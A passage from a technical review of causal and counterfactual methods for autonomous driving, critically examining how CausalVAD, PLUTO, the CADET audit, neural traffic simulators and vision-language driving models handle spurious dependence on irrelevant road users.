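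*Beyond Patterns* reports a minADE over five candidates of 1.17 metres on nuScenes, compared with 1.18 for NEST, the best earlier model in its table. With an artificial noise input like that of Liu and colleagues, at eight times the highest strength used in training, the error rose to 1.40 metres, compared with 1.59 for NEST.

CausalVAD, from Tang and colleagues, applies the idea to planning. An existing planner, VAD, first processes the whole training set, and a clustering algorithm groups its internal features for objects, map elements and moving agents. The centres of these groups, 10 for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for agents, become fixed prototypes. Tang and colleagues then train a new planner from scratch. One module adjusts its classification of objects and map elements, and another uses attention to the prototypes to estimate a spurious component *C* of the features *S*, which a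 learned gate *G* partly subtracts:

$$S_{\text{clean}}=S-G\odot C$$

On nuScenes, CausalVAD's average distance from the recorded path was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 metres for VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD. Its collision rate was 0.11%, compared with 0.44% for VAD-tiny. Tang and colleagues call 0.54 metres the lowest error of all the methods they compared, but their table gives 0.34 metres for ORION. In Bench2Drive's closed-loop tests, CausalVAD completed 19.42% of routes, compared with 14.18% for VAD-tiny.

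### Whether the prototypes are confounders

Back-door adjustment is valid only if *c* accounts for the common causes of *X* and *Y* and isn't an effect of *X*. If *c* is a step through which *X* affects *Y*, adjusting for it removes real influence. Neither a clustering algorithm nor a prediction loss can show whether *c* meets these conditions.

The prototypes in CausalVAD are averages of the planner's own features, so they contain whatever is common in the data, whether causal or spurious. Tang and colleagues chose 10 object prototypes because nuScenes has 10 object categories, and they expected at least one typical context for each category. The clusters could just as well represent the categories themselves. Tang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation, not as proof that it identifies causal effects.

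CausalVAD also uses the same training loss as VAD, so training does not lead the gate to remove a spurious link that lowers the loss. CRiTIC's graph and SEAD's learned vectors have the same problem.

The supposed confounder in *Beyond Patterns* is a map that the predictor already receives. A car in a left-turn lane will probably turn left, so a forecast should use the actual lane rather than average over generated ones. The generated variants may still help by making the model less sensitive to small map details.

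Researchers could test the premise directly in a simulator by hiding a known common cause, such as a traffic light, and checking whether the learned prototypes correspond to its state. None of the three papers reports such a test.

### Which tests isolate the causal step

| Method | Forecasts or plans for | Deletes non-causal agents | Comparison used to isolate the causal step |
|---|---|---|---|
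| Invariance penalty (Liu and colleagues) | Pedestrians | No | Same network with different penalty strengths |
| CILF (Li and colleagues) | Vehicles | No | Whole method against none |
| CaDeT (Pourkeshavarz and colleagues) | Vehicles | Yes | Parts removed, accuracy only |
| SEAD (Ge and colleagues) | Pedestrians | No | Ordinary self-attention in its place |
| *Beyond Patterns* | Vehicles | No | All causal parts removed at once |
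| CausalVAD (Tang and colleagues) | The self-driving car | No | Each module removed in turn |

Liu and colleagues make the clearest comparison, because they keep the network the same and know which input is spurious. However, they chose an input whose strength varies between the training locations, as the penalty requires.

In CaDeT, splitting the features lowered minADE on Argoverse 2 from 0.93 to 0.88 metres, and the full method lowered it to 0.71. Adding random variation to features is also a common form of regularisation, and the paper doesn't test the same variation without the causal split. It also doesn't report deletion sensitivity for the partial versions, so it is unclear which part makes CaDeT stable.

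Ge and colleagues replaced SEAD's module with ordinary self-attention, and the gain disappeared. They conclude that the gain came from causal intervention. But the replacement also removed the module's 32 learned vectors, which could have helped by storing common motion patterns without representing any confounder.

In *Beyond Patterns*, removing the causal parts raised the error on nuScenes from 1.17 to 1.59 metres. But the version without them also had a simpler decoder, and LAformer has an error of only 1.19 metres without any of these parts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the causal step contributes.

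Tang and colleagues tested CausalVAD with corrupted inputs instead of deletions. Strong noise in the features of other agents raised its collision rate from 0.11% to 0.38%, and VAD-tiny's from 0.44% to 1.87%. The noise affected causal and non-causal agents alike, so the test doesn't show whether CausalVAD distinguishes between them. When the researchers set the car's own speed to zero in the input, the planning error grew about ninefold for both planners, so CausalVAD still depends heavily on that input.

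Each of CausalVAD's two modules improved planning on its own, but together they add 4.7 million parameters to VAD-tiny's 119.3 million. Tang and colleagues argue that dropout would discard useful information along with spurious information, but they don't compare the two methods. Changing the clustering algorithm left the error at 0.53 or 0.54 metres, and halving or roughly doubling the number of prototypes raised it only to 0.58 or 0.56. Tang and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the content of the prototypes matters little. Training the same modules with random vectors in place of the prototypes would help distinguish these explanations.

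## Spurious dependence in learned planners and traffic simulators

A wrong forecast matters on the road only if it changes what the self-driving car does. Many newer systems produce no separate forecast that a researcher could check. An end-to-end planner turns camera images directly into a path and learns by imitating recorded drivers. Planners that learn by imitation can also acquire a spurious dependence on other road users. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a planner that slows down because the cars around it do, and not because the light is red.

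### Open-loop scores and the car's own speed

Researchers often test end-to-end planners on nuScenes by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network on the car's past path and speed, without camera images or laser scans. Its error was about 20% lower than the error of planners that perceive the scene.

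The car's past path came from a human driver, so it may have given the network an unfair hint. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and kept only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. The network's error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two camera-based planners that also receive the car's own motion. The researchers then altered VAD's inputs one at a time.

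| Change to VAD's input | Average error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 | 0.54% |
| Own speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71% |
| Own speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing but still did better than a version with working cameras whose planning module did not receive the car's motion (0.72 metres). Most nuScenes scenes show straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always right. The inertia problem in imitation learning has a similar origin.

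If blanking every camera adds only 9 centimetres to the error, a planner's dependence on one irrelevant car would hardly affect it. The lower nuScenes error that Tang and colleagues report for CausalVAD is therefore weak evidence that the method removed spurious dependence.

Collision rates on recordings can also be misleading. UniAD has an optional step that adjusts the planned path to avoid other road users. Li and colleagues found that it lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of collisions with the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

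*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as fast and still meaningful, and attributes their weaknesses to the choice of test scenes and metrics. Li and colleagues partly agree, since the images and drivers in simulators are also unrealistic. But even with better scenes, a test can detect spurious dependence only if it changes the road users in the scene and checks how the plan responds.

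### Training a planner with road users removed

PLUTO makes such changes during training, learning from altered copies of each recorded scene. Its inputs are a list of road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights. In some copies, Cheng and colleagues remove road users whose future positions do not overlap the self-driving car's path. The recorded path should still be right, so PLUTO trains on it as usual. In others, they remove the vehicles ahead, so the recorded path may no longer be right. They also insert a vehicle ahead, remove road users that interact with the car, or switch the traffic light.

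An additional loss compares PLUTO's internal representations of the original scene and two copies:

$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{s^{+}/\sigma}}{e^{s^{+}/\sigma}+e^{s^{-}/\sigma}}$$

Here *s*<sup>+</sup> is the similarity between the original and a copy that keeps the correct plan, and *s*<sup>−</sup> is the similarity between the original and a copy that may change it. The setting *σ* is 0.1. If *s*<sup>+</sup> is 0.9 and *s*<sup>−</sup> is 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If *s*<sup>−</sup> falls to 0.5, the loss is 0.02.

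A planner that ignored all road users could not lower this loss when the copies differ only in which road users are present. Both similarities would be 1, so the loss would stay at 0.69. The deletion test for predictors does not guard against a model that ignores all road users.

The rule for choosing which road users to remove is cruder than human labels. If a car stops before a crossing and stays there, its recorded path never reaches the pedestrian it stopped for. The pedestrian would count as irrelevant if overlap of positions were the only test, and removing them would teach PLUTO to stop at an empty crossing.

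Cheng and colleagues tested PLUTO in closed loop on nuPlan, where the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds while the other road users replay their recorded paths. Training with the altered copies raised the overall score from 90.69 to 91.66 out of 100. The gain came mainly from comfort and progress, while the collision score barely changed, from 97.57 to 97.59. The comparison covers 280 scenarios, so fewer than three of them going from 0 to 100 would produce the same gain. In an earlier step, randomly hiding parts of the car's own state raised the overall score more, from 87.04 to 89.64.

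PLUTO added all the alterations at once, so the result doesn't show how much removing irrelevant road users contributed. *AlignDrive* (2026) objects that dropping and inserting agents, as PLUTO does, mainly affects perception and influences planning only indirectly. The objection fits the copies with a changed plan, which PLUTO never uses to train a path, but it fits less well for the removal of irrelevant road users, where PLUTO must reproduce the driver's path.

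### Auditing a finished planner

Retraining is expensive, and it doesn't reveal what an existing planner depends on. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, propose an audit that leaves the planner's weights unchanged. (Despite the similar name, it has nothing to do with CaDeT, the trajectory predictor with inverted attention.)

The audit first removes one agent *i* from the planner's internal list and measures how far the plan moves, *r<sub>i</sub>*. It then estimates from geometry whether that agent could matter:

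$$\rho_i=c_i\cdot\max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\cdot\omega_i$$

*c<sub>i</sub>* is the detector's confidence that the agent exists, *π<sub>i</sub>* is its overlap with the corridor the car can drive through, and *τ<sub>i</sub>* rises as a possible collision gets closer. The weight *ω<sub>i</sub>* is higher for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. On a single frame, the two measurements combine into a mismatch score:

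$$m_i=\frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}\,(1-\rho_i)$$

The audit flags any agent with a mismatch above 0.5, unless its *ρ* is 0.6 or more. It then masks the flagged agents and reruns the planner. In the simulated scenes that Guo, Chen and colleagues built, an average roadside mailbox has a relative influence of 0.84, a *ρ* of 0.06 and a mismatch of 0.79, so the audit flags it. An average vehicle in the car's way has a relative influence of 0.76, but the audit doesn't flag it because its *ρ* is 0.78.

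Patterns in the training data can't directly distort an estimate based on geometry, but such an estimate can miss road users that matter. A car waiting in the next lane has a *ρ* near zero, yet masking it could remove the planner's best clue to a traffic light it can't see. A pedestrian who affects the planner's car only by making a bus brake may also seem irrelevant.

The formula can also flag a real obstacle. If the detector is only 30% confident about a vehicle directly ahead and the class weight is 1, *ρ* is at most 0.3. If that vehicle also influences the plan most, its mismatch is at least 0.7, and the audit would mask it even though it is the vehicle the car most needs to avoid. Dividing by the largest influence in the frame also gives the most influential agent a relative influence of 1, even if removing it barely changes the plan.

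### What the audit found in SparseDrive

Guo, Chen and colleagues audited SparseDrive, a publicly available end-to-end planner, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected agents. Removing an agent classified as relevant on geometric criteria changed the plan by an average of 0.046, relative to the plan's size, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant agent. The ratio of the unrounded averages is about 9.5, so SparseDrive distinguishes fairly well between the two groups.

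More worryingly, the audit found that the strongest irrelevant agent in a frame had an average influence of 0.048, about the same as an average relevant one. But this compares a maximum with a mean, and the largest of the roughly 40 irrelevant influences in each frame will usually be far above their average. If the influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 would average 0.021. The measured value is more than twice that, so a few irrelevant agents do seem to have an unusually strong influence. A fairer comparison would be between the strongest irrelevant agent and the strongest relevant one in the same frame.

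Guo, Chen and colleagues also report that the 150 flagged agents had a higher average influence than the 64 relevant ones (0.056 compared with 0.041), and call this a direct sign of causal confusion. However, the audit selects agents partly for their high influence, so a high average among them is expected.

Masking the flagged agents made the plans slightly worse by the usual measure.

| Agents masked | Average error (m) | Collision rate | Stability |
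|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.00% | 0.887 |
| Flagged by the audit | 0.96 | 0.08% | 0.896 |
| Most influential, without the geometric check | 0.99 | 0.16% | 0.881 |

The stability score is 1 minus the average change in the plan when the researchers delete the agents classed as irrelevant based on geometry. It rose by only 0.009, and the paper describes this version of the score as an upper bound on the true effect.

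Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude from the small change in error that open-loop error can't measure causal reliance. The experiments with blank cameras support that view. But the error did rise by 8%, perhaps because the masked agents provided useful evidence, or because SparseDrive plans badly when part of its input is missing. With 81 frames and no closed-loop test, the results can't distinguish these explanations.

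### Planted shortcuts and an easy stability score

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes with a mock planner that follows hand-written rules. The planner brakes for hazards in its way, but they also made it brake for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards when it is sunny, so they know exactly which dependences are spurious. The audit's headline F1 score on this test is 0.92, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.89.

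The real hazards for this planner are vehicles and pedestrians in or near the corridor, and the planted shortcuts are mostly static objects outside it. The geometric estimate uses almost the same distinction. None of the scenes contains a car that is irrelevant to the planner's path but reveals the state of a hidden traffic light. The F1 score therefore shows only that the audit finds the kind of shortcut it was designed to find. The score fell to 0.61 for a mock planner that relied only weakly on the shortcuts.

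In the most extreme of these scenes, the mock planner braked for three irrelevant objects and covered 23.0 metres. With the objects masked, it covered 35.9 metres. This illustrates how spurious dependence could cause needless braking, but the researchers wrote the fault into the planner.

The same experiments show a problem with stability scores. Masking every object classified as irrelevant by geometry removes 67% of all objects. If the test then deletes those same objects, nothing changes, and the planner scores a perfect 1.00 whether or not it depended on them. Guo, Chen and colleagues therefore insert an irrelevant object that was not in the audit.

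| Objects masked | Share masked | Stability with inserted object | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.82 | – |
| Flagged by the audit | 13% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| All that geometry rates as irrelevant | 67% | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Deleting most of the scene still gives the greatest stability. Of the deleted objects, 72% had never affected the planner. Deletion does no harm in these scenes because the irrelevant objects contain no useful information, but in traffic they often do.

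### Simulators that expect to control every car

Planners increasingly train in traffic simulators that are neural networks. Schofield and colleagues tested what happens when such a simulator no longer controls every vehicle. They ran each scene twice, first with the simulator, TrafficBots V1.5, moving all the road users, and then with the self-driving car replaying its recorded path while the simulator moved everyone else.

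In one scene, the simulator normally sends the self-driving car through an intersection without slowing, but in the recording the car stops when the light turns yellow. When the simulator replays that stop, the simulated vehicle behind drives into the car. A planner trained in this simulator could learn that stopping at lights causes collisions.

Schofield and colleagues measure realism by comparing simulated and recorded traffic on nine features, such as speed, distance to other objects and collisions. Replaying the self-driving car's path changed the realism of the standard set of road users by 0.025 on average. For road users labeled as causal for the self-driving car in CausalAgents, the change was 0.042, or 68% more.

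This difference is not evidence of spurious dependence. Influence between two cars often goes both ways, so vehicles that affect the self-driving car should also respond most when its behaviour changes. The collision in the example shows the opposite fault, a failure to react to a car that matters. Rahimi and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that predict how simulated pedestrians move.

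The simulator has learned from scenes in which one network controls every road user, so its predictions can depend on the car in front moving as that network would move it. To weaken this dependence, Schofield and colleagues use control dropout, which gives an agent a 10% chance during training of following its recorded motion instead of the simulator's prediction. They count a scene as confused if replaying the self-driving car's path lowers realism by more than 0.05, either overall or for the other road users.

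| Simulator | Realism | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

Control dropout more than halved the confusion with little loss of realism. GUMP was more realistic than TrafficBots when it controlled all road users, but it showed confusion more than twice as often. SMART hardly changed. Schofield and colleagues attribute this to its open-loop training, in which it learns from recorded positions and never from its own earlier predictions. These figures cover only the standard road users. With the causal ones included, the original TrafficBots showed confusion in 24.8% of scenes.

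### Stated reasons and actual driving

Some recent planners are vision-language-action models that output a path and a short justification for it, such as "slowing for the pedestrian". If the justification reliably described what determined the path, reading it would be an easy way to find spurious dependence.

*CausalDriveBench* tests this with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. Some ask whether a visible object affects the self-driving car now, could soon do so, or is a distractor with no plausible influence. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four scored below chance, partly because unparseable answers count as wrong. Driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points less accurate on distractors than on objects with a current influence, so they tended to overestimate the influence of irrelevant objects. General-purpose models had the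 opposite tendency.

Accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to path error, with a correlation of −0.1. The paper concludes that language and driving are decoupled, but 13 models are too few to establish this, because the result is compatible with true correlations from about −0.6 to 0.5. Path error on nuScenes also depends heavily on the car's own motion, so it would be a poor measure of causal understanding even with many more models.

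A more direct test replaced the written reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, with justifications for contradictory actions. The model's planned path did not change, but the test covered only one scene.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited the camera image instead of using the text. In 210 nuScenes scenes, they used an image generator to replace one object at a time with plausible background and measured how far Alpamayo 1's average path moved. Vehicles and pedestrians in the car's way had a strong influence, as did traffic lights despite their small size, but in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

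The ranking was unstable. Across three random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. Removing an object brought the closest path nearer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases, about as often as random changes would. Rerunning the model on the unedited scene with new seeds would show how much of each shift is noise. Panda and colleagues gave the model a single still image and blanked its other cameras, so it may behave differently with its usual inputs.

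Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, examined whether practice in causal reasoning helps. They trained five small vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. One version of each model explained how the accident could have been avoided before giving its decision, and the other gave only the decision. Oh and Lee then masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background.

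People changed their decision mostly when the cause was masked, but the models generally did not show this pattern. With the extra reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was masked, 55% when an irrelevant object was masked and 52% when background was masked. Without the reasoning, it changed its decision in 46% of cases under each type of masking.

The reasoning did make the models more cautious. After the initial training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down in 69% of videos without an accident, compared with 25% for the version without reasoning. In a separate test on general driving scenes, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning moved sideways by at least 0.3 metres in 3.1% of its planned paths, compared with 8.9% without such training. Since most nuScenes paths are straight, moving sideways less often could improve an open-loop score even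 if the model is no better at identifying causes. Oh and Lee warn that their findings may not carry over to closed or specialised driving models.

*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports plans that led to collisions even though the model's reasoning described the scene correctly. The paper's system, GroundAct, links each road user named in the reasoning to a module that predicts how close the car will come to that road user and corrects the path if necessary. The main planner still receives the whole scene, so road users not named in the reasoning can also influence the plan.

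### Evidence from closed-loop driving and the road

None of these studies links a crash or a driving fault on a real road to a road user that had no influence on the car. Crash investigations and recall records could still contain such a case. To confirm one, investigators would have to rerun the car's software on the recorded inputs with that road user removed and find that the fault disappeared.

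PLUTO provides the closest evidence from simulation, and its collision score hardly changed. Guo, Chen and colleagues leave closed-loop tests of their audit to future work. GroundAct was tested in closed loop, but to see whether attention to the right road users improves a plan, not whether attention to the wrong ones makes it worse.

A direct experiment would run the same simulated scene many times with and without one bystander and compare how often the car crashes or brakes for no reason. The other simulated drivers would have to react to the car but not to the bystander; otherwise, the bystander could affect the result through them. The experiment would also need to count the crashes that the bystander prevents by revealing a hidden hazard.
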